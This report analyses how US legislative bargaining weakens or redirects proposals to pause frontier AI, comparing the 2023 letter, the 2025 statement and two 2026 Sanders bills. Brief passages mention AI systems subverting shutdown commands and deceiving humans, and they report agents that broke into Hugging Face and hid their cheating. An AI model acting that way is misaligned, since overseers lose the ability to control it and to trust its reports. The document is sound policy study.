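# How policy proposals are weakened in legislative negotiation, and what failed proposals achieve: the case of a pause on frontier AI

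## Pauses, bills and the ways a proposal can change

A pause on frontier AI halts some part of the development of the most capable general-purpose AI models until a set date or until a condition is met. People in the field call these frontier models, and laws often define them by how much computing power a developer used to train them. Campaigners, researchers and some legislators have proposed several kinds of pause since 2023. Once such a proposal reaches a legislature, committee members, party leaders, a second chamber and a president can each demand changes in return for their consent, and officials then fill in the details of whatever passes. Often no law passes, and one that does may do less than its supporters wanted or something else altogether.

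### What a pause would halt, and why people disagree about it

Most pause proposals would halt the training of models more capable than existing ones and leave ordinary AI products alone. They differ in how the halt ends. An open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would instead stop advanced development until a new federal department had issued safety rules. The same bill would permanently ban "superintelligence", which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

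Supporters argue that nobody yet knows how to control much more capable systems, and that a halt would give governments time to write rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders thinks it irresponsible to let companies continue when their own leaders acknowledge that they are losing control, and that he fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Some people in the industry agree. Cappelletti quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thinks the present course will most likely end in existential catastrophe.

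Opponents of a pause object for different reasons. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called the industry's warnings overstated and said companies could slow themselves down if they wished, but that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because America would lose its edge to China. President Donald Trump called the whole issue a "hoax". Both statements appear in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Other critics accept that the danger may be real but object to the remedy. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, resist a mandatory domestic pause without a matching international agreement. This difference matters to a negotiator because someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has little reason to want any version of the bill, while someone worried about China might vote for a pause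 that starts only when China signs a treaty. An amendment to that effect would gain votes but might postpone the pause forever.

The technology governance specialist Nuala O'Connor said in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) that it is uncertain whether any legal mechanism exists for a federally mandated, industry-wide pause. The most straightforward way to create one is a statute, which is why the proposal goes to Congress.

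Preemption means that a higher government's laws override a lower one's. For example, one House bill of 2026 would set federal duties for large AI developers and preempt state laws on AI development for three years. "Moratorium" is Johnson's word for a halt to development, but it is also the common name for a proposed federal bar on states regulating AI. A headline about an "AI moratorium" may therefore refer to a pause, which restrains developers, or to a nearly opposite policy that restrains regulators.

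### From draft to regulation

Only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill in Congress, so an outside group with a proposal must first find a sponsor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the member's aides usually then work with the chamber's legislative lawyers to turn the policy into statutory language, and the member may circulate the text in search of co-sponsors. The proposal can change a good deal at this stage, and outsiders see very little of the process. The sponsor can refuse a colleague's edits, but may lose a co-sponsor by doing so. The drafters must also turn a phrase like "advanced AI" into a definition that a company's lawyers and a judge can apply, and in doing so they decide which companies the pause would stop.

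The bill then goes to committee. In the House, the Speaker refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, and each committee works only on its own part. The Senate almost always refers a bill to a single committee. A pause bill that creates a new department, sets prison sentences and instructs diplomats would probably go to several House committees. Each committee receives far more bills than it can handle, and its chair picks the few it will consider. The chair can therefore stop a bill by doing nothing, without holding a vote or giving a reason.

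If the chair does take the bill up, the committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, the meeting at which members propose and vote on amendments. An amendment can replace the bill's entire text. The chair can also set the sponsor's bill aside and start the markup from a new draft. A majority vote sends the result to the full chamber, usually with all the committee's changes combined into one replacement text, so a reader has to compare the two versions to see what changed. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect to have that majority, which suggests that much of the bargaining is over before the public meeting begins.

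The House and Senate handle bills very differently on the floor, where the full chamber meets. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills come up. Most of these go through under suspension of the rules, a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For other bills, the Rules Committee, on which the majority party has nine seats to the minority's four, decides which text the House will debate and which amendments, if any, members may offer. A representative who wants to weaken or repair a pause bill on the House floor therefore generally needs the leaders' permission to propose the change.

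In the Senate, individual members have the leverage. Debate on most questions is unlimited, so senators can filibuster, holding off a final vote by prolonging debate or threatening to. A bill needs only a simple majority to pass, but ending a filibuster takes three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes. A bill with 55 firm supporters may therefore never reach a final vote, and each of the five senators it still needs can demand concessions. Senate amendments also usually do not have to concern the bill's subject. A senator could attach preemption of state AI laws, or something unrelated to AI, to a bill about pausing development.

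Both chambers have to pass the same text. The second chamber usually accepts the first one's bill unchanged. When it doesn't, it can send back an alternative version, which the Congressional Research Service notes may even be on a different topic. The chambers may then trade versions until one accepts the other's, or they may appoint a conference committee with members from both to negotiate a compromise. A majority of each chamber's negotiators must approve the compromise, which then goes to both chambers for a vote with no further amendments. A legislator who dislikes what the conference did to the pause can then only vote for or against the whole package.

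The President faces a similar choice, with ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely happens, so Congress typically has to accommodate the President's position during drafting and in committee. Most of the veto's influence on the text comes at those stages, and a count of actual vetoes would badly understate it. In the European Union, by contrast, no president can veto a law. The Commission alone proposes most laws, and the Parliament and the Council of national ministers amend them and must agree on one text, usually in closed three-way talks with the Commission.

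A proposal can still change after it becomes law in the United States, because Congress often leaves the details to a federal agency, which writes binding regulations through a process called rule-making. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the default procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, typically takes public comments for at least 30 days, and may revise the proposal before issuing a final version. A White House office reviews significant rules before publication, partly to check that they fit the President's policy preferences, so a president who signed a pause reluctantly gets another chance to shape it. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority, ignored the required procedure or violated a constitutional right. They can also order an agency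 to act when it has delayed unreasonably. Congress can pass a resolution overturning the rule or deny the agency money to enforce it.

If a pause lasts until safety rules exist, its length depends on how quickly an agency writes them. A slow agency prolongs the pause, perhaps for years, while a hasty one can end it almost immediately by issuing minimal rules. Either can happen without anyone amending the statute.

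### Dilution and drift

One way a proposal can change along this route is dilution, which leaves its purpose in place but makes it achieve less. For example, a hypothetical bill might halt for two years every training run above 10^26 operations (the number of arithmetic steps in training), so that regulators have time to develop safety tests. If a committee raises the threshold to 10^27, the bill still gives regulators time, but it halts fewer runs. If nine companies had planned runs above the old threshold and only two have plans above the new one, the other seven carry on as before.

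Drift from intent is a change that makes a proposal serve a different purpose, whether or not it also weakens the proposal. Suppose a senator amends the same invented bill so that the halt binds only foreign-owned developers and lasts ten years instead of two. The bill is now much harsher for the companies it covers. But it mainly shields domestic companies from competition, and it gives regulators no extra time to prepare for those companies' models.

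Neither label means much unless the change is measured against the proposal's stated purpose, which is what its authors said, on a named date and in a named text, that it should bring about. Suppose negotiators replace the pause with a duty to publish safety reports. Someone who thinks the bill's purpose is "safer AI" will call this dilution, perhaps severe dilution. Someone who thinks the purpose is "time" will say that the bill now serves a different purpose. They disagree about what the authors wanted, and examining the amendment can't settle that.

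The number of amendments doesn't measure how much a bill has been weakened, because some amendments repair or strengthen it. Under the invented bill, a developer could avoid the threshold by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. An amendment that counts those runs together would close the loophole. Narrowing a bill can also help. The Congressional Research Service points out that the more precise a statute's directions are, the less discretion an agency has to develop its own policy objectives. A precise definition that certainly covers eight companies may therefore be worth more than a vague one that might cover twenty.

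Political scientists already use the word "drift" in three senses, all of which concern a law after it has passed. Policy drift occurs when a rule stays the same but the world around it changes, so that the rule has a different effect. The usual reference is *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004), which studied American social policy since the 1970s. It found that most programmes resisted outright cuts, but the protection they offered grew less complete as people's circumstances changed. A pause with a fixed computing threshold could drift in the same way. If better methods let developers build equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the threshold would stop covering those models even though nobody had amended the law. Drift from intent, by contrast, requires someone to change the proposal.

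Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency departs from what a law's makers wanted. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast analysed it in the late 1980s and argued that legislators use administrative procedures to constrain agencies in advance. The Congressional Research Service lists rules inconsistent with congressional intent among the common criticisms of delegating power to agencies. Under a pause law, the new regulator might read "advanced AI" so narrowly that the law covers no existing company.

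Coalitional drift, a concept from Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle, occurs when a later majority departs from the aims of the one that passed a law. If the legislators who enacted a pause lose an election, their successors may cut the regulator's funding or press it to grant exemptions. The remedy for this conflicts with the remedy for drift by the agency itself. Close supervision by Congress keeps an agency faithful to whichever legislators are in office, including later ones who oppose the pause. Independence protects the agency from those successors but also leaves it freer to depart from the law's aims on its own.

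### The position in December 2026

No pause on frontier AI had become law in the United States by early December 2026. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026), and Newsweek described bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches still waiting in committee. Bills that don't become law expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the 120th Congress convenes in January 2027, and may rewrite them. Democrats will control both chambers, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), but Trump remains President. Londono (2026) expects that AI legislation will need to survive his veto, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato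 Institute.

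## Recording what a pause proposal is meant to do

The purpose of a pause needs to be recorded before bargaining starts, because people who have negotiated for a year may come to believe they originally wanted roughly what they got. "Slowing AI down" is too vague, since almost any burden on the industry would satisfy it. To be usable, the record also needs to state what the proposal would do in practice.

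### A checklist for pauses

Seven questions cover most of what negotiators can change in a pause on AI.

- What stops? A pause can halt the training of new models, their release to customers, the sale of specialised chips, or the construction of the data centres that house the chips. These are not interchangeable. Under a halt on releases, a company can go on training models and using them itself. Under a halt on construction, it can go on training in the buildings it already has.
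- Above what threshold? Drafters have used computing power, electrical capacity, comparison with a named model and comparison with human ability. A company can estimate computing power before training starts, but it can measure a model's abilities only once some version of the model exists.
- Whom does it bind? The answer may be the companies that volunteer, every developer in the country, or foreign firms that sell there as well. Government and military laboratories need a mention of their own, because they are an obvious candidate for an exemption.
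- How long does it last? A term can be fixed, have only a minimum, or be open-ended.
- What ends it? Possibilities include a date, an agency's decision, a scientific finding and a new statute. Unless it is a date, somebody has to decide that the condition holds, and the record should name that person or body.
- Who enforces it, and with what powers and penalties?
- What must other countries do? A pause can start regardless of them, wait for a treaty, or put pressure on them through trade.

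The record should also include any of these questions that a text leaves open, because somebody will fill the gap later and will probably present the addition as a clarification.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) answers most of the questions. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training, measured in computing operations, and verify the limits by tracking AI chips and checking their use. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, but people would keep access to current AI applications. If a negotiator removed chip tracking, the stated limit would stay the same, but the parties, who don't trust one another, would lose their main way of checking it. The checklist would show this change under enforcement.

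### Whose purpose counts

A single author can write down what a proposal is for, but a legislature can't, according to Kenneth Shepsle, whose work on coalitional drift came up earlier. *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992) argues that individual legislators have intentions but a majority of them need not share one, so "legislative intent" is close to a contradiction in terms. Members vote for the same text for different reasons, and majority voting can produce a result that doesn't reflect any stable preference of the group.

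Three options can each lose a majority vote to one of the others. Suppose three blocs of equal size must choose between a pause, a law that only requires safety reports, and no law. Bloc A likes the pause best, then reports, then no law. Bloc B likes reports best, then no law, then the pause. Bloc C likes no law best, but would take a short pause over permanent reporting requirements. A and C would vote for the pause over reports, A and B for reports over no law, and B and C for no law over the pause.

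The outcome then depends on the order of the votes. Congress usually votes on amendments before final passage. If the bill is a pause and a member moves to replace it with a reporting law, the amendment fails, and then the pause itself is voted down, leaving no law. An observer might conclude that the legislature wanted no regulation, although two thirds of its members would have preferred the reporting law to none. If the chamber had instead voted first between the reporting law and no law, and then between the winner and the pause, the pause would have passed.

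Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast were more hopeful. In *Legislative Intent* (1994), they treated a statute as a bargain and argued that some statements about it deserve more weight than others, above all those of the members whose consent the bill needed. This helps a court interpret a finished law, but it helps less with an early proposal, when nobody yet knows whose consent it will need. The proposal's stated purpose is a more modest baseline that leaves open what those who later vote for the bill intend.

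Signatories raise the same problem as legislators, and the open letter of March 2023 is the best-documented case. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, organised the letter, and more than 1,000 people signed it early on. The signatories asked for a six-month halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month.

In September 2023, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, debated whether to pause AI. *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, describes the letter calling for a six-month pause as a compromise so watered down that nobody in the debate would defend it, even though several participants had signed it. Six months was shorter than the gap before laboratories would have trained their next big models anyway, and everyone would have ended up roughly where they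 began. The positions participants actually held included saving the pause until just before models became dangerous, pausing until a regulator existed, and stopping altogether. David Manheim, another contributor, found that opponents and supporters meant different things by "pause". For example, the argument that careful laboratories would fall behind careless ones is a good objection to a voluntary halt, but not to a treaty that binds them all.

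The letter therefore has a clear text but no single purpose. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s had the opposite problem, a shared slogan but no agreed text. A careful record of the letter would list the rival purposes and who held each one. If a legislature had later enacted the six-month pause exactly as worded, the signatories who wanted a regulator could still have reasonably called it a failure.

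### Four texts compared

The 2023 letter had three notable successors. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans, and lists signatories ranging from Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. Sanders then introduced two bills. The March 2026 bill is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). For the September bill, the table relies on the sponsors' summary and on *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which describes the text as introduced.

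| | Open letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 | Data centre bill, March 2026 | Superintelligence bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training | Development of superintelligence | Construction and upgrading of AI data centres | Superintelligence altogether; work on advanced AI for a time |
| Threshold | "More powerful than GPT-4", with no measure | AI vastly more capable than humans | AI work "at scale", or over 20 megawatts with certain equipment | Ban: better than humans in most domains, or able to destroy or disempower humanity. Pause: 10^25 training operations |
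| Who is bound | All AI laboratories | Not specified | Anyone building or upgrading such a data centre | Any person or entity |
| How long | At least six months | Open-ended | Open-ended | Ban permanent, pause open-ended |
| What ends it | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | A later law that expressly ends it | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| Who enforces it | The laboratories, or governments if they don't act quickly | Not specified | Department of Energy | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
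| Other countries | "All key actors" should take part | Not specified | No US computing hardware for AI without comparable laws | US to seek international agreements |

Comparing the rows shows how much the idea changed in three and a half years, before any committee had amended anything. The proposed halt first targeted training, then superintelligence, then buildings, and then superintelligence and advanced AI together. The conditions for ending it changed too. The 2025 signatories wanted a prohibition that could be lifted once scientists agreed that the work was safe and the public supported it, which this report calls a long pause. The September bill's ban on superintelligence has no provision for lifting it, so somebody who signed the 2025 statement in good faith could still oppose the bill.

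On thresholds, the September bill reaches further than the 2023 letter. The letter's signatories objected only to systems stronger than GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations. The bill sets its threshold at about half that amount. However, three years of progress had made models of roughly that scale ordinary, and Epoch had already counted more than 30 of them by mid-2025.

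### The March 2026 bill

Sanders announced the March bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the 2023 letter as a precedent, and the bill's findings quote both the letter and the 2025 statement. From the day of enactment, the bill would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data centre. It would not stop training or any particular kind of model, so a developer with enough computing power in existing buildings could begin its largest training run the next morning. The halt would constrain training only when developers outgrew those buildings, and better methods could delay that.

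The bill defines an AI data centre in two ways. A site qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. It also qualifies if its capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either liquid cooling for its hardware or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. The 20-megawatt threshold is low, since the largest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts, and sites below it can still qualify under the "at scale" test. The second test doesn't mention AI, so a large scientific supercomputer could meet it without training a commercial model.

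The rule for ending the halt is stricter than it looks. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws to ensure all of the following:

- federal review and approval of AI products before release;
- policies to prevent job losses from AI, and a sharing of the companies' wealth with the public;
- for any data centre built afterwards, no increase in consumers' electricity bills, no harm to the environment, no government subsidy, union jobs, and the consent of affected communities.

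Even then, the moratorium would continue unless one of those laws expressly ended it. It would have no expiration date, and no agency could lift it. Legislative inaction would then favor the moratorium's supporters, because 41 senators could usually block a repeal by filibuster, just as 41 can usually block a moratorium today. A president could also veto a repeal.

The conditions have less legal force than their wording suggests. One Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without doing anything about bills, jobs or subsidies. The conditions are better understood as a public statement of what the sponsors wanted in return for letting construction resume. If a future Congress did take them literally, the environmental condition might be impossible to meet for any building that uses a lot of electricity, which would in effect turn the moratorium into a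 ban on such buildings.

The bill's enforcement provisions also reflect its many purposes. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering eleven required items, including water use, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and greenhouse gas emissions. None of the items is the number or size of the models trained there. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, conduct inspections and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill includes no fines or prison terms.

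The bill would require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires Congress to pass. The United States itself would lack such laws at enactment, because Congress would not yet have passed them. Under a strict reading, an ally with excellent safety rules but no provision on union jobs or local consent might not qualify for the exports.

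### Whether to add other causes

Sanders could have drafted a halt with a single condition, federal review of AI products. The argument for adding others is that a bill needs votes, and few voters are thinking mainly about extinction. A union member, a household with a rising electricity bill and a town that doesn't want a data centre nearby can all support a halt on construction without having a view on superintelligence. According to a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact in 2026, up from 41% a year earlier. The alliance can also cross party lines. Sanders and Bannon had already found common cause against data centres, as reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Extra conditions also give a sponsor something to trade away later.

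But each condition also brings its own opponents. A senator who wants safety reviews but dislikes union requirements has a reason to vote no. The allies may also leave separately. If technology companies agreed to pay for their own power stations, the households would have what they wanted, but the people worried about loss of control would have gained nothing. A bill with many conditions is also harder to judge after bargaining. A final law might satisfy everything on electricity, subsidies, unions and local consent but drop the federal review. Counting the conditions met would make that law look like a success, but for someone whose purpose was time to make AI safe, it would be an almost complete drift from intent.

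The bill's findings list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the industry leaders who have called for "reasonable pauses". Neither remark endorses the bill's moratorium, which would begin whether or not anyone else paused. Hassabis would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did.

The wider coalition seems worth having for a bill to halt data centre construction, because people who object to data centres want to stop the same thing. It makes less sense for a bill about training, because a farmer's complaint about water has nothing to do with the size of a model. In either case, the drafter can protect the bill's central purpose by ranking its conditions in writing at the start and marking the one without which the bill is no longer worth passing. A halt on construction alone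 is also only a partial pause, and Holden Karnofsky, who would have liked the whole world to pause, was unsure in 2023 whether a partial one would be good.

### The September bill and the definition of superintelligence

The September bill again targeted the models themselves. Its stated purpose was to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The sponsors' summary no longer included the conditions on jobs, unions and electricity. Within six months, the same senator had proposed two halts with different targets and largely different purposes, so a negotiator who referred to "the Sanders pause" could mean either.

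The wording of the ban varied even on the day it was announced, 3 September. The press release described a ban on systems that surpass human intelligence, that could overthrow governments, or that have "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the accompanying summary by Sanders and Casar, instead lists subverting shutdown commands among the capabilities whose removal the new agency would supervise, so a system with that ability would be repaired rather than outlawed.

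The summary defined superintelligence broadly, as any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, be easily modified to do so, or disempower humanity, including by undermining the US government. When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, Stan described the first test as beating human performance in *most* domains or tasks. Cappelletti and Roll Call also reported "exceeds". If these reports are exact, a system that only matched human performance would no longer meet that test.

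No committee was involved in this. The Senate was in recess until 14 September (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*), and the House had nothing before it. Anyone who used the 3 September summary as the baseline would later count the narrower definition as a concession to opponents, although the sponsors had probably just tidied their own draft. The March bill changed less, and a U.S. Senate draft from the evening before its introduction has the same provisions as the version Sanders introduced.

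The definition could cover models that already exist, depending on which humans the drafters had in mind. Suppose the new department tested a current model on 100 kinds of intellectual work, and it beat the average adult on 70 of them and specialists on 30. (These figures are invented, though leading models already outperform most people in mathematics, programming and many written examinations.) Under the introduced definition, which requires a model to exceed human performance in most tasks, this model would be superintelligent if compared with the average adult but not if compared with specialists. Under the earlier summary, it might have qualified even against specialists, since 30 kinds of work could count as "a broad range". The choice of tasks matters just as much, because a list full of plumbing and nursing would give a different result from a list of examinations.

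That choice determines whether a model falls under a temporary pause, after which its developer can apply to the department for a charter, or under a permanent ban on development and deployment. Under the summary, the agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Customers could lose a product they use every day. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. The sponsors presumably didn't intend to eliminate the existing industry, but a court would start from the bill's text.

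Another provision could apply more easily to existing models. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify one's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch. If the provision is a ban, the sponsors' own evidence suggests that it would apply at once. Their announcement referred to an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, and according to Axios those agents also tried to hide their cheating, which looks like a capacity to deceive humans.

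The definition also doesn't fully match the bill's stated purpose. The sponsors object to machines that people can't control, but the first test measures how well a machine thinks compared with humans. That test could cover a brilliant system that always obeys and miss a mediocre one that already ignores instructions to shut down. An amendment that replaced the comparison with a test of control could exempt several of the most capable models and still bring the bill closer to its purpose. A reader who had only the definition as a baseline would record that amendment as dilution.

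The temporary pause could not end until the department was fully staffed, so its length would depend on hiring as well as on the pace of rule-making. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. The proposal needs to define "fully staffed" with a number, or at least name an official who certifies it.

### What became of the two bills

The Senate referred the March bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day Sanders introduced it. Even Democrats, who were possible allies, publicly rejected it as "China First" and "idiocy", according to *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto. The phrase "China First" does not account for the bill's export controls, which would have denied American hardware to China unless it adopted similar laws, although China could still have used its own chips.

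Several employees of AI companies endorsed the September bill, but other advocates of regulation withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends. Democratic control of the next Congress removes one obstacle, but some Democrats disliked the March bill.

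Passage may not have been the only aim. Six weeks before the midterm elections, Sanders said of superintelligence, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). This stated purpose belongs in the record beside the others, because a bill that never leaves committee can still achieve it.

Local votes on data centres in November 2026 gave some communities the kind of direct say that the March bill would have guaranteed everywhere. Such a vote can keep a data centre out of one town, but the developer can still build in another and train whatever it likes there. People who vote against a data centre may be thinking of noise, water or their electricity bills, so campaigners can't safely count them as supporters of a pause on frontier AI.

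## Estimating how far bargaining will move a bill

Once drafters have written down a proposal's purpose, they can estimate how much of the proposal is likely to survive. They can use a simple model from political science that Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978. Their example was a school board that asks voters to approve a budget. If the voters refuse, the schools get a fallback amount that the law sets in advance. Voters who think the fallback is far too low will accept a budget well above the one they would have chosen, so a board that likes to spend can propose a larger one.

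### The agenda-setter model

The same reasoning works for a pause. Policies can be placed on a scale from 0 (no restriction on frontier AI) to 100 (a full pause). Each person has a favourite point on the scale and likes a policy less the further it is from that point, in either direction. The proposer writes a bill. The pivot, whose consent the bill needs, can accept or reject it but can't change it. If the pivot rejects it, the status quo stays in force.

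Call the status quo q and the pivot's favourite point p. Suppose that q is below p and that the proposer wants more than p. The pivot will accept any bill that is at least as close to p as q is. Since q lies p − q below the pivot's favourite point, the strongest acceptable bill lies the same distance above it:

p + (p − q) = 2p − q

The strongest bill that can pass is therefore the smaller of the proposer's ideal and 2p − q.

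If there are no restrictions now (q = 0) and the pivot would like a few (p = 20), the limit is 40. At exactly 40 the pivot doesn't care whether the bill passes, so a proposer might offer 39 to be safe. A proposer who wants only 25 gets 25. One who wants a full pause (100) gets 40, the same as one who wants 40, so in this model a more ambitious opening demand gains nothing.

The pivot in this example ends up with a law twice as strong as they wanted because they could not amend the bill. If they could, they would set it at 20. The rules on amendments, which are usually looser in the Senate than in the House, can therefore change the result by up to 20 points here. A cautious forecast would range from p to 2p − q.

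Suppose that before the vote the companies adopt voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, and that these raise q to 10. The limit on how strong the law can be falls by the same 10 points, to 2 × 20 − 10 = 30, because the pivot is now less unhappy without a law and will put up with less to get one. The limit falls only if the pivot expects the commitments to last. A pivot who thinks the companies will drop them within a year should still treat q as close to 0.

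Persuading the pivot moves the limit by twice the change in p. If a serious accident moved p from 20 to 25 and q were still 0, the limit would rise from 40 to 50.

### More than one pivot

Most bills need several people's consent. Keith Krehbiel applied this idea to the American system in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), focusing on the senator whose vote ends a filibuster and the members whose votes override a veto. George Tsebelis extended it in *Veto Players* (2002) to any person or body that must agree to a change of policy. In both versions, each of these players has a limit on how strong a bill they will accept, and the bill can be no stronger than the lowest limit.

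If the example has a second pivot at 15 and q = 0, that pivot accepts nothing above 2 × 15 − 0 = 30, so the proposer gets 30, even though the pivot at 20 would have accepted 40. With the voluntary commitments in place, the second pivot's limit is 20.

| Status quo | One pivot, at 20 | Two pivots, at 20 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 |

If the status quo were already at 17, nothing could pass, because the pivot at 15 would block any increase and the pivot at 20 would block any decrease. Krehbiel calls the range between the two pivots the gridlock interval. A policy inside it can survive for years even if most legislators would prefer something stronger.

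The midterm elections changed which legislators are pivotal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in January 2027. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

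A President differs from other pivots because Congress can override his veto. Suppose q is 0, the President's favourite point is 5, and the least willing member needed for an override is at 15. The President would sign nothing above 10, but the proposer could offer 30 and still have the votes to override him. That would require many Republicans to defy their own President, and they may care more about the consequences of that than about their favourite points on AI.

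The person who controls the calendar is another pivot. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in September that his chamber would not act on AI before the elections (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Like a committee chair, he can stop a bill that has majority support by not scheduling it.

The choice of procedure can also create a pivot. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. Fast-tracking a bill normally requires unanimous consent, so the pivot is the senator who likes the bill least. If that senator's favourite point and the status quo are both 0, the limit is 0. The two defeats are therefore very weak evidence of what 60 senators would have accepted.

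### What the model leaves out

The limit 2p − q holds only if the pivot dislikes too much regulation exactly as much as too little, and many legislators don't. If a pivot at 20 dislikes each point above 20 twice as much as each point below it, a move from 0 to 20 makes up for only ten points of excess, so the limit is 30 instead of 40. The directions in which these figures move matter more than their exact values.

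Nobody can observe p either, and the pivot has a reason to understate it. A pivot at 20 who convinces everyone they are at 15 will get an offer of 30 instead of 40, and 30 is closer to what they want. A senator who says a bill goes much too far may believe it or may be bargaining for a weaker bill.

A proposer who is unsure where the pivot is must choose between a safe offer and a gamble. Suppose q = 0 and the pivot is equally likely to be at 15 or 25. An offer of 30 passes either way, while an offer of 50 passes half the time, for an average of 25, so the safe offer is better. If the pivot is equally likely to be at 10 or 30, the safe offer falls to 20, while an offer of 60 averages 30. A proposer who cares about the average would then gamble and end up with no law half the time, so a bill's failure doesn't prove that its sponsor was naive.

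The scale itself is a bigger problem. It can measure dilution, such as a higher computing threshold or a shorter pause, but not departure from the bill's purpose. A drafter could score a law that only requires safety reports as "10", but the score wouldn't show that the law no longer provides any extra time. A negotiator still has to compare the new text with the stated purpose.

Legislators also want things unrelated to the scale. House Democratic leaders have considered a special committee on AI, but according to Semafor reporting cited by Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they want to protect their jurisdiction. A pause bill that gave these leaders a role might win their support without being weakened. Bargaining over several issues lets a proposer offer a reluctant pivot something other than a weaker bill, which is the only concession available when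 bargaining covers a single issue.

### Preemption as payment

The federal AI bills of 2026 usually paired safety rules with preemption of state AI laws, which gave each side a reason to accept what the other wanted. Sponsors said they wanted to replace a "patchwork" of state rules with one national standard, which developers would find easier to follow. Preemption without safety rules had done badly in 2025, when the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove Senator Ted Cruz's proposed bar on state AI laws from a larger bill, as Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) recounts.

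In the earlier example, suppose the pivot at 20 values preemption as much as ten points on the scale. With q = 0, they will now accept a bill up to 50 instead of 40. Whether this is a good trade for a safety advocate depends on how much they value the state laws it would preempt, so advocates who agree on the bill's text may still disagree about whether to support it. The package is worth 45 to an advocate who values those laws at five points, which is better than 40, but only 35 to one who values them at 15.

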